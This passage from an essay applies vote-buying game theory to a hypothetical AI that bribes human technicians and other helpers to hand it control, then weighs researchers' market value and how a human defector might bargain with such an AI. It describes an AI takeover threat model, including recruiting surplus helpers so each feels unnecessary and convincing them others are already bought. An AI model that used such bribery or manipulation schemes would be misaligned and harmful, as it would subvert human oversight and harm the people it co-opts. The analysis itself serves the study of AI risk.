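An AI could buy a decisive amount of help for almost nothing. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows how an outsider can control a committee at no cost by rewarding decisive votes differently from others. In the paper's example, a property developer wants three neighbours to sell a green area they own together. Each would lose an amount L if they sold, and two votes are enough to approve the sale. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus L if that vote proves decisive.

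If the other two neighbours vote the same way, the third can't change the outcome, so she gains a penny by voting yes. If they split, her yes makes the sale go through, but the developer compensates her for the loss and adds a penny. Each neighbour is therefore better off voting yes, however the others vote. All three vote yes, which means no single vote is decisive, so the developer owes no compensation and gets the land for three pennies.

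Now replace the neighbours with three technicians, each with a hall. Any two of the halls would be enough for the AI to win, and each technician would lose the equivalent of $1 million if it did. The AI could buy all three halls for $3 with the same kind of promise. Each technician could truthfully say that her hall made no difference, but together they would have handed over the country and lost the equivalent of $3 million.

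The scheme has several weaknesses. It fails if the decision has to be unanimous, because then every yes is decisive and the AI has to compensate everyone. If the AI can offer only a fixed payment for each hall, it has to pay about $2 million, enough to cover two technicians' losses. The scheme also costs more if people dislike taking part, whatever the result. If each technician would need $100,000 to make up for her guilt, the cheapest successful offer costs about $300,000 in total. The technicians could also protect themselves with a binding agreement to punish anyone who accepted. The scheme also depends on their believing that the AI would pay $1 million to a decisive helper, although it expects never to have to.

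A buyer can also exploit the same weakness with fixed payments, though less dramatically. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, consider three committee members whose losses are private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two votes are again enough. A buyer who approaches only two members must offer each 1, the largest possible loss, to be sure of both, at a total cost of 2.

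Approaching all three is cheaper. If members accept whenever their loss is below some level v, the chance that exactly one of the other two accepts is 2v(1 − v). A member whose loss is exactly v therefore expects accepting to cost her

v × 2v(1 − v)

This is at most 8/27, when v is two thirds. Offering each person slightly more than 8/27 is therefore enough to persuade everyone, and the three bribes cost about 8/9 in total, less than half as much as two large ones. In larger groups, Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that the cheapest plan bribes at least about 50% more people than the buyer needs, or everyone if the group is too small for that.

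An AI may thus recruit more helpers than it needs so that they will help for little in return. A helper who learns that the AI had plenty of others should not conclude that it never needed people like her. It may have recruited the others to make her feel unnecessary. The related paper *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* gives the example of the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who was accused of bribing jurors. According to testimony against him, he tried to convince them that he had already bought the jury.

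### What companies offered AI researchers

Pay offers to AI researchers give a rough estimate of what skilled people add to AI development. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. The *New York Times* later reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta and then accepted about $250 million. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's offer to another researcher, Andrew Tulloch, could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, though Meta disputed that description.

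Deitke's reported pay comes to about $62.5 million a year. In 2025 Meta spent around $70 billion on data centres and other long-term investments. A researcher who made that investment just 0.1% more useful would be worth more than Deitke's pay. So the offers suggest that Meta thought a few people could make a very valuable difference, but not that it expected any one of them to decide who leads in AI.

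Their pay is an uncertain guide even to their value to Meta. Newspapers report the largest offers, and the highest bidder may be the company that most overestimated the candidate. Much of the pay may depend on future share prices or on staying for years. Hiring a rival's researcher also hurts the rival, so a company might pay far more than the researcher's contribution to AI progress as a whole is worth.

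These offers also came before AI systems did as much research as they do now. According to Udinmwen, AI researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents by November 2026, a rate of $8.4 million a year. A company that gives one person that much computing power presumably values her judgement about how to use it. But if agents learn to choose their own experiments, the company may keep buying the computing power without her.

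### Excusing and bargaining

A defector has reasons both to overestimate and to underestimate his own importance. He will want to claim that only he can do the job when he asks the AI for more money, and that anyone could have done it when he defends himself to other people. Even small exaggerations compound, because the estimate is the product of three inputs. If the well-placed helper divides each input by ten when excusing himself, his estimate falls from 1 in 800 to 1 in 800,000. If he doubles each when bargaining, it rises to 1 in 100.

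Asking the AI would not settle the matter, because it would rather pay him less.

He could try to find one estimate of δ that he would accept as the basis for both reward and punishment. Suppose the AI would pay him in proportion to that estimate, and a human court would later punish him in proportion to it. Exaggerating his contribution would then bring him more punishment as well as more money, and claiming to be unimportant would reduce his pay.
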